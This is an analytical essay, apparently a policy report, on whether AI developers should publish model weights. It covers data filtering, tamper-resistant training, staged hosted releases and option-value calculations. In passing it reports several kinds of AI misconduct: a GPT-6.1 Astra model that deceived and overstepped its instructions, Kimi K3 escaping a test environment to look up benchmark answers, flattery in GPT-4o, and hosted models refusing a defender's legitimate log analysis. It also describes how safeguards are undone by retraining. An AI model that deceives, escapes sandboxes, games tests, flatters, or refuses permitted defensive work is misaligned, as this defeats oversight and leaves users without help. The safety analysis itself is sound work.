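Tests caught a danger in GPT-6.1 Astra, the closed model that OpenAI cancelled in September 2026 because it was deceptive and overstepped its instructions. OpenAI had called the model state-of-the-art in several fields, including cybersecurity and science (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model*), so the company gave up a valuable product because of the test results.

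A test that finds no danger is harder to interpret. In the same month as Krueger's warning, Anthropic acknowledged that extensive evaluations could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help moderately well-funded state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic released the model only as a service, so it could still respond if the model proved able to give such help. The developer of an open model with the same unclear result would have to decide whether to withhold a model that might be harmless, knowing that a release would be permanent even if the model proved dangerous.

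Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models could reach OpenAI's High level if progress continues at a similar pace. Developers who relied on worst-case testing would then have to withhold such models, unless they had found a way to make the models themselves less dangerous.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A developer can try to remove dangers before publishing the weights by controlling what the model learns. Most safeguards teach a model not to use knowledge it already has, so an attacker only has to get the model to use it again. If the model never learned the knowledge, the attacker has to supply it.

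O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried filtering dangerous biology out of training data. They compiled a list of terms from 24,453 documents on subjects that could be relevant to biological weapons, and a program flagged training documents using these terms. More than 90% of the documents passed. The strictest version of the filter discarded the rest. In a looser version, for the last phase of training, a small language model read the flagged documents and let the harmless ones back in. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing as the training.

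The researchers then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on filtered or unfiltered data. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder of two tests of risky biology, and their general abilities did not suffer noticeably. They also resisted 10,000 rounds of further training on the missing material, which used about 300 million tokens (short pieces of text). Other researchers had usually needed no more than a few hundred rounds to undo safeguards added after training.

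The researchers themselves say 10,000 rounds is not very much. Their attempt took about 17 hours on two data-centre processors, and an attacker with the same equipment could run more rounds. They think good teaching material would be harder to obtain than computing power. The collection they used, together with its tests, cost over $200,000 to produce, and it is fairly harmless by design. A government weapons programme would already have better material and the experts to choose it, but an amateur would have neither. Filtering therefore protects mainly against amateurs, who are also the people most likely to lose access when a developer withdraws a closed model.

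A filtered model can still use information it is given. When the researchers supplied a passage that contained the answer, the filtered models did well on their questions. This matters less if the user could have just read the passage, and more if a capable model can explain a difficult paper, notice what is missing and combine it with other papers. The models in the study were too weak to show how large that effect might be. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge from filtered training data.

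OpenAI had less success with a milder measure. It cut several collections of biology texts to about half their size for gpt-oss, but not for o4-mini, a closed model with similar general ability. If the cut had worked, gpt-oss should have been worse at biology, but the two models scored about the same after OpenAI trained both to stop refusing.

Casper and colleagues say the contrast between these studies suggests that the details of filtering matter, and note that developers often don't publish them. The most important detail is probably how much is removed. A student who reads half the textbooks on a subject still learns most of it, because the books repeat each other. O'Brien and colleagues removed nearly everything they could find. OpenAI used a separate filter to remove hazardous material from gpt-oss's training data, but the comparison with o4-mini doesn't show how well that filter worked.

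Filtering is even harder for hacking, as Moonshot found with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model became steadily better at exploiting software flaws as Moonshot trained it more. Moonshot had not intended this, and traced the ability to security material in the general training texts and security exercises in a later training phase. It removed both from the version it meant to publish but kept ordinary programming tasks.

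Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in widely used software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the affected program's source code and a short hint, and had to write an attack that took control of the program. A version trained on the full data succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the filtered version on 81%. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, adds that the older Kimi K3 succeeded on 33.3%. The extra training had raised the score by about 57 points, and the filtering removed only a sixth of that gain.

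The filtering may have mattered more than this suggests, because DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test. The unfiltered Kimi would have been better at hacking than DeepSeek's model, while the filtered one was slightly worse. If marginal risk is measured only against other open models, that difference could change the decision from withholding the weights to publishing them. Moonshot reasoned similarly, saying it did not want open weights to extend the frontier of hacking ability. The filtering succeeded by this standard, even though the filtered model can exploit four out of five of the flaws it was tested on.

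These results fit O'Brien and colleagues' suspicion that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model learns from a small share of its training documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness. Hacking seems to lie in between. It requires some special knowledge, but much of it is skilled programming, which a developer can't remove without ruining the product. Casper and colleagues list abilities useful for both attack and defence as an unsolved problem for filtering.

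Moonshot argues that open models help people check old software that rarely gets a security review, but filtering weakens the model for these defenders too. A developer hosting a model could give the full version to a hospital's security team and the filtered one to everyone else, whereas a public download has to be the same for everyone. Both the hospital and a criminal could train their copies further on security material. Moonshot's comparison doesn't show how quickly that would restore the missing ability, which is the kind of question OpenAI's worst-case tests were meant to answer.

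### Training a model to resist later changes

Researchers have also tried to make such retraining fail. They accept that the model has dangerous knowledge, and try to train it so that altering it either makes it useless or takes a lot of work. If this worked, a developer could publish a capable model whose safeguards stayed in place without supervision.

UK AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* concludes that people can quickly and easily undo current safeguards. In their 2026 review, Casper and colleagues expect that enough retraining on enough data will undo any model's safeguards. They think the most developers can realistically hope to do is make harmful changes sufficiently burdensome.

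O'Brien and colleagues compared their filtering with circuit breaking, one of the best of these methods, which trains a model to scramble its own processing of harmful subjects. The two worked about equally well on unaltered models. But the effect of circuit breaking, unlike that of filtering, faded when the researchers retrained the model, even on harmless text. A hospital that adapted a model protected by circuit breaking to its own records might therefore weaken the safeguard without meaning to.

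This is probably because training a finished model changes its behaviour more than its knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues quote earlier research that found such training typically adds a thin "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath.

Circuit breaking had one advantage over filtering, because it made models worse at using dangerous information that someone gave them. Models with both safeguards generally resisted attacks best. But no combination withstood every attack the researchers tried, and an attacker can try others that the researchers didn't think of.

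Making a model hard to alter also helps less than it might seem, because only one person has to do the work. Suppose stripping a model of its safeguards cost $100,000 (an invented figure). Few criminals would pay that, but if one wealthy enthusiast did and uploaded the result, everyone else could get it for free. 10a Labs found thousands of language models without safety training online, which suggests that plenty of people are willing to share them. The difficulty therefore has to deter the most capable person who might publish an altered copy, not just the typical attacker.

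It also has to deter that person for as long as anyone wants the model. Anthropic could repair Claude Fable 5's safeguards for every customer, but a way around a safeguard inside published weights will keep working on every existing copy. A resistant model might still give defenders a few extra months, which could help with software flaws that companies can fix quickly. No published result yet justifies relying on that resistance against a danger that would last for years.

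### What twelve days as a hosted service can reveal

A developer that doubts its own tests can let people use a model before anyone can download it. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its apps and API on 23 October 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 4 November, the date Raschka's comparison of open and closed models gives for their release. During those twelve days, Moonshot could watch how people used the model and still decide not to publish the weights.

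Moonshot had released Kimi K3 in much the same way in July, which gives some idea of what outsiders can learn in so short a time. The hosted service began on 16 July, and the weights were due by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment on 23 July. In the simulated 32-step network attack, K3 reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2, until then the best open model at hacking, reached step 11, while the best American models averaged 28.5. The testers reported that K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop attacks.

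A week was therefore long enough for well-prepared testers to estimate roughly how dangerous K3 was at hacking and to find that its safeguards were weak. But they called their results preliminary. They could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and their overall estimate of its hacking ability came from a single set of 41 tasks.

Moonshot then released the weights, as The Decoder reported in *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). K3 attracted attention in August because, according to Constantin, it had escaped from a closed test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. The July assessment doesn't mention this behavior. The escape doesn't prove K3 was too dangerous to publish, and closed models have done similar things. But a staged release is supposed to reveal this kind of surprise in time, and Moonshot's stage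 ended too soon to do so.

Short stages miss many problems because some rarely come to light. If a certain kind of problem appears at random, on average once every 30 days of public use, the chance of seeing it at least once is about 33% within twelve days and 95% within three months. If it appears only once every six months on average, the chance within twelve days falls to about 6%. Twelve days would usually have been enough to reveal the flattery in GPT-4o's April update, which OpenAI's own tests had missed and users noticed over a weekend. But people need much longer than that to invent new tools and techniques around a model.

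Misuse is especially likely to stay hidden until the weights are published. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported both the limits on hacking and the plan to publish the weights. A criminal who read about them had good reason to wait until he could run the model privately, where Moonshot couldn't monitor him. If Moonshot saw little abuse in those twelve days, that would be weak evidence of what people would do with their own copies.

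Outsiders who use a model only through an API also cannot find out what it could do after retraining. UK AISI recommends audits in which testers have full access to the model, and considers these audits and control of the training data the two most important measures for open-weight models. During the hosted stage, a developer could give the weights to a few auditors and ask them to repeat the kind of worst-case study that OpenAI did on its own model. Each extra copy adds some risk of a leak, as happened with Meta's LLaMA. If the developer already plans to publish the weights, a leak would mostly make the release happen earlier, but the developer could no longer cancel it.

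The value of such a test depends on whether the developer is prepared to act on the result. When Moonshot AI launched K3 as a service, its *Kimi K3* (2026) said the company was working with hosting partners and open-source developers to "align technical details and ensure a reliable rollout". That is a sensible use of the time before the weights are released, but it does not help decide whether to publish them. For K3.1 Pro, Moonshot again announced a deadline for the weights at launch. Neither Constantin nor Maier mentions any finding that would have led the company to postpone their release. Moonshot had made its main safety decision earlier, when it filtered the training data.

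The staged releases of Z.AI's GLM-5.3 and OpenAI's GPT-2 left the developers more room to change their minds than Moonshot's twelve-day schedule did. Moonshot could have kept that schedule and gained more from it by stating on 23 October which results would keep the weights private, such as a finding by outside testers that K3.1 Pro could take over a well-defended network. Testers would then have known what to look for first, and customers would have known that the weights might not be released on 4 November.

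## Weighing guaranteed access against the power to withdraw as capabilities rise

A developer that keeps its weights private for a few more months delays benefits that users could have now. Economists have studied choices like this since 1974, when Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, examined irreversible decisions. They found that waiting can have a value of its own if people learn something useful in the meantime.

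### What waiting is worth

In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain future values with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often, even if they don't mind risk.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains the reasoning with a forest that an owner could clear for farmland. Suppose, in invented numbers, that clearing it now is worth 100. Keeping it is worth either 160 or 20, with equal odds, and later research will show which. The average is 90, so an owner who has to decide today should clear it. But an owner who waits for the research can keep the forest if it proves valuable and otherwise clear it then, which would be worth 70. The average of 160 and 70 is 115, which is 15 more than clearing it now.

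Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, shows where this gain comes from. Let K be the later value of keeping the forest, C the later value of clearing it, and E the average over the possible research findings. For an owner who has kept the forest so far, the option value is E[max(K, C)] − max(E[K], E[C]). The first term is the expected value of choosing after learning the findings, and the second is the expected value of choosing without them. In the example, the difference is 115 − 90, or 25. The option value can never be negative, because the owner is free to ignore the research. But it has to outweigh the loss from not clearing at once, which is 10 here, leaving the gain of 15.

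Waiting has this value only if the step is irreversible, the future is uncertain and people learn something during the delay. The OECD notes that they gain nothing by waiting if nothing can resolve their ignorance.

Publishing a model's weights is like clearing a forest, because neither can be undone. Hosting the model is like keeping the forest, except that people are using the model in the meantime, and their use is one of the main ways to learn whether it is dangerous.

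### How economists have applied the idea to AI

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy whose industries can switch to a powerful new technology that may turn out to be harmful. If it does, some of the industries that adopted it will be unable to switch back. The best course in the model is to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster as time passes without a disaster.

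Their most surprising result is that it may be best to adopt a technology more slowly when it improves faster. They assume that more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Faster growth also makes the distant future matter more, so the loss from a short delay is small by comparison. The result holds when the possible damage exceeds the technology's benefits. It concerns the spread of AI through industries, but it also gives a reason to be more cautious about publishing weights as capabilities rise.

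Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people discover dangers as time passes. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, considers the case where they learn only from real use. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods but does damage of 4 per period if it is harmful, and people value the second period at 90% of the first. These numbers are invented, but the reasoning follows Gans's equations. If people can't learn anything, adopting AI is worthwhile only when the chance that it is harmful is below 25%. If they can learn from using it and then stop, adoption is worthwhile up to a chance of about 39%. If they can learn but not stop, they should adopt it fully at once only when the chance is below about 15%. Above that, they should start more slowly or not adopt it at all.

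A hosted release resembles Gans's case where people can stop, and an open release resembles his case where they can't, so his analysis supports offering a model as a service early and publishing its weights later. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) makes a similar point about companies that buy AI. A small pilot teaches them something about how AI would work for them and leaves the larger decision open, while waiting teaches them nothing about this. Gans's calculation, however, optimistically assumes that full use reveals any harm by the end of the first period, when some dangers of AI models could stay hidden for years.

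In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) study how the order in which attackers and defenders get a new AI model affects their race over software flaws. A defender has to find a flaw, write a fix, test it and wait for users to install it, while an attacker needs only a working exploit. The attacker therefore has less to do even if both get the model on the same day. In their analysis, giving it to the defender first works better than publishing it immediately or withholding it from both. They estimated the AI models' abilities partly by questioning a panel of language models, so their work is better evidence for letting defenders go first than for any particular length of head start.

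*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) comes closest to addressing the choice between open and closed weights, and it includes a one-time penalty for copies that nobody can recall. The paper compares four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of them, early access for defenders followed by publication in 31.3%, permanent control by the developer in 18.3%, and open weights with few restrictions in 6.8%.

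These percentages depend on which assumptions Commey included, so they are not probabilities. Permanent control was best in 32.3% of cases with a wider range of assumptions, but in only 7.7% with a narrower range. A simpler calculation has the same weakness, but makes it easier to see which assumptions determine the result.

### An illustrative calculation

The calculation below compares publishing a model's weights with keeping them closed. All the values are invented, and the unit could be any measure of benefit or harm.

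| Input | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| G | Benefits of openness other than assured access, such as lower prices and easier research | 10 |
| q | Chance that users of the closed model lose it in an unwarranted withdrawal | 0.3 |
| L | Cost of that loss to users | 20 |
| p | Chance that a serious danger emerges after release | 0.02 |
| H | Harm that follows if nobody withdraws the model | Varies |
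| m | Share of H that people could not cause with what is already available | 0.5 |
| r | Share of that added harm that a withdrawal would prevent | 0.9 |

Publishing the weights brings the other benefits of openness and protects users from an unwarranted withdrawal. Together these are worth G + qL, or 10 + 0.3 × 20 = 16. But publishing also allows harm that a withdrawal could have prevented. Half of H would happen anyway, because attackers have other tools, and a withdrawal would come too late to prevent a tenth of the rest. The expected harm from publishing is therefore p × r × m × H, or 0.009H.

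Publishing is better when G + qL is greater than p·r·m·H. With these values, the two sides are equal when H is about 1,780. If one unit is $10 million, the benefits of openness are worth $160 million, and the developer should publish unless the possible harm exceeds about $17.8 billion.

That is 111 times the benefits. The ratio depends only on p, r and m, so if a more capable model doubled both the benefits and the possible harm, the decision would stay the same. Rising capabilities are a reason not to publish if the possible harm grows faster than the benefits, or if danger becomes more likely.

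### Adding a hosted trial

A developer can also host the model for a while and then publish the weights unless it finds a serious danger. Suppose that the delay costs users a tenth of the benefits of openness, or 1.6 of the 16, and that the trial reveals half of all dangers. There is then a 1% chance (half of p) that the developer finds a danger and keeps the model closed. Compared with staying closed, the choices are worth:

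- **Opening at once:** 16 − 0.009H
- **Trial, then opening:** 0.99 × 14.4 − 0.0045H

At an H of 1,780, opening at once and staying closed are worth the same, so a developer who had to choose between them today would be indifferent. The trial is worth about 6.3 more than either, which is its option value minus the value lost to the delay.

The best choice depends on how much harm is possible, how likely danger is, and how much of the harm people could already cause by other means:

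| Assumptions | Open at once | Trial, then open | Stay closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.02, m = 0.5 | H up to about 390 | About 390 to 3,170 | Above about 3,170 |
| p = 0.1, m = 0.5 | H up to about 100 | About 100 to 610 | Above about 610 |
| p = 0.1, m = 0.05 | H up to about 1,030 | About 1,030 to 6,080 | Above about 6,080 |

If more capable models are more likely to prove dangerous, p rises, as it does from 2% in the first row to 10% in the second. Both limits then fall by about three-quarters or more, so a possible harm of 1,000 would justify a trial in the first row but permanent closure in the second.

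In the third row, danger is just as likely, but other tools can already do 95% of the harm. The limits rise tenfold, and a harm of 1,000 no longer justifies even a trial. The second row could describe the first developer to release a model with a dangerous ability, and the third row could describe a developer that releases a similar model later, so two equally capable models can deserve different treatment.

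As a rough rule, a trial is useful only if the share of the dangers it reveals is larger than the share of the benefits lost by running it. If the trial in the first row found only a tenth of the dangers, it would never be the best choice. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights eleven days after it began hosting the model. The delay did little harm to users but was too short to reveal rare problems.

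Developers may also share less information when outsiders most need it. *Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) treats AI companies' releases as a series of options, some cheap and reversible, others costly and hard to undo. It predicts that a company will publish fewer performance and safety results just before a major release. Buhai has not yet tested this prediction against data, but it is a reason for a trial to include outside testers who can publish their own findings.

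A trial could end based on its results instead of on a set date. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) analyses a regulator who limits how widely companies may use a new technology while still learning about its risks. The best policy is to loosen the limit as the regulator becomes more confident that the technology is safe, and tighten it as the regulator becomes less confident. For an open model, the regulator could widen hosted access this way, but could not restrict access again once the weights were published.

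### Which inputs rest on evidence

There is some evidence about r, m and q. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o and the June shutdown of two Claude models show that the supplier of a closed model can act within days. But the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored had much the same fault, so setting r at 0.9 favors closed models. If withdrawal prevented only 46% of the added harm, matching the chance of success in the earlier illustration, the first break-even point would rise from 1,780 to about 3,480.

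Testers can estimate m by comparing a new model with existing ones on dangerous tasks, as Britain's AI Security Institute has done for hacking. They can't yet say how much actual harm a higher score makes possible.

Users estimating q know that sudden withdrawals happen. OpenAI gave three days' notice before ending support for Codex, and a US government order in June shut down Claude Fable 5 for almost three weeks. But these are too few cases for a reliable rate, and people disagree about whether the June order was warranted. The US government takes the risk seriously for its own work. According to Commey, a national-security memorandum from the same month requires agencies to prevent suppliers from unilaterally disabling or substantially changing critical systems.

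The values for G and L are guesses. Someone could estimate L for one hospital from the cost of replacing its model and testing the new one, but nobody has done so for all of a model's users. G is harder to estimate because it includes research and products that don't exist yet.

The least certain inputs are p and H. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity about the risk that people would cause an epidemic that killed 100,000. The median expert put it at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if language models gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. The extra 1.2 percentage points would average 1,200 deaths a year. A single open release would add only part of that risk, because the estimate covers all language models together.

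The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the same experts expected two measures together to bring the risk almost back to its original level. Developers would keep the weights of frontier models closed and make their safeguards hard to get round, and companies that make synthetic DNA would screen customers and orders. This suggests that keeping weights closed could prevent a lot of harm, but the combined forecast doesn't show how much of the effect would come from screening DNA orders, which is also possible with open weights.

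Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including how long skilled attackers need to find a substitute for a withheld model and how many attackers could act only if the model were publicly released. Estimating these would improve the decision more than refining the formula would. Similarly, in a study of Costa Rica's forests that the OECD describes, option value mattered much less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how much the forests benefit the rest of the world.

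### When staying closed can't be undone either

Some consequences of keeping weights closed could be permanent, although the calculation assumes that the developer can reverse that decision later. A few companies might use the income from their hosted models to get so far ahead that nobody could catch up, and then use their wealth to shape the laws that are supposed to restrain them. A government that controlled those companies could use the same models to watch its citizens and suppress opposition. Publishing the weights ten years later might not restore the lost competition or freedom.

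The OECD describes a similar problem in climate policy, where money spent on cutting emissions may be impossible to recover, but the warming that happens during a delay can't be undone either. When both choices can do permanent damage, the fact that one is irreversible doesn't show that the other is safer.

If staying closed adds a 1% chance of entrenched power, which would do harm of 1,000, publishing gains another 10, for a total of 26. This raises the first break-even point from 1,780 to about 2,890. Commey tested a one-time harm of this kind, covering political capture and security breaches at the company that controls the model. Permanent control was best in 25.8% of cases when this harm was in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 12.7% when it was in the highest.

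The danger of entrenched power should count in favour of publishing a model only to the extent that publication would reduce it. Publishing one model may reduce it only a little, because the developer can still keep the next one closed. A country's policy towards all open models could matter much more.

This argument is also stronger against permanent closure than against a trial. Power probably takes years to become entrenched, so a trial of a few months would add little to the danger. But a developer that profits from secrecy might keep extending the trial. To prevent this, an outside body could decide when the trial ends, or the developer could promise in advance to publish unless testers found one of the dangers specified in the promise.

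### Harms too large to average

The calculation multiplies the chance of harm by its size, which works poorly when the harm is enormous and its chance is tiny. Suppose someone gives human extinction an H of 10 billion and thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that a model will cause it. With the original r and m, the expected harm from publishing is 4,500, compared with benefits of 16. The developer would have to keep the weights closed because of a probability that no test could distinguish from zero. The same reasoning could rule out almost any powerful technology.

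Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, reply that AI's benefits might be just as extreme, because it could prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. This is a reasonable answer to people who want to stop developing AI, but a less convincing argument for open weights, because a hosted model could provide many of the same benefits. The comparison should include only the extreme benefits that depend on publishing the weights.

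Economists have also found that the answer depends on how people value very good and very bad outcomes. Acemoglu and Lensman cite work by Charles Jones on AI that raises economic growth but has a small chance of causing human extinction. Whether people should use such AI depends largely on how much they dislike risk and whether greater wealth can keep making them better off without limit. If it can't, extra growth does less to justify risking everyone's life as people get richer.

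One alternative is to set a fixed limit on the chance of extreme harm and refuse to publish any model that exceeds it, whatever the benefits. This avoids assigning a numerical value to the harm of extinction, but someone still has to estimate the chance of extreme harm. It would therefore be more practical to tie the limit to abilities that testers can measure, such as whether a model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. Below the limit, developers could still weigh ordinary harms, such as fraud or break-ins at companies, against the benefits of publishing.

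### When open models help defenders

The calculation so far has left out the harm that open weights can reduce when defenders use them. Commey reports that Hugging Face turned to its own copy of GLM-5.2 after the July break-in because commercial hosted models had refused to help. The evidence, more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, contained real attack commands, which the hosted models' safeguards treated as offensive activity.

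Suppose publishing a model lets defenders prevent 10% of the harm that attackers could cause with other tools. With the first row's values, this lowers the expected harm from publishing from 0.009H to 0.008H and raises the break-even point to 2,000. The effect is much greater with the third row's values, where attackers could already cause 95% of the harm. Publishing then lets defenders prevent 9.5% of H, while keeping the model closed would prevent only 4.5%. In that case publishing is better whatever the size of H, and its advantage grows as H does.

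That reversal depends on why the model adds so little harm. If equally good open models already exist, defenders can use those, and another one hardly helps them. The case for publishing is much stronger if skilled attackers have stolen a comparable model or can rent one through a front company, while ordinary defenders can't get one. Commey shows that withholding a model can then delay defenders more than the attackers it is meant to stop. Withholding may still stop amateurs, who have no other way to get the ability.

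Defenders can also get some of this help without publication. Commey suggests that suppliers could give identified emergency teams a special mode that accepts real attack material and records everything they do. A large hospital could arrange this in advance, but volunteers who maintain widely used software might not qualify. Early access helps only if its recipients finish their defences before attackers find a substitute. Commey calculates that a one-year head start has only an 11% chance of success if defenders need two years on average and attackers three months.
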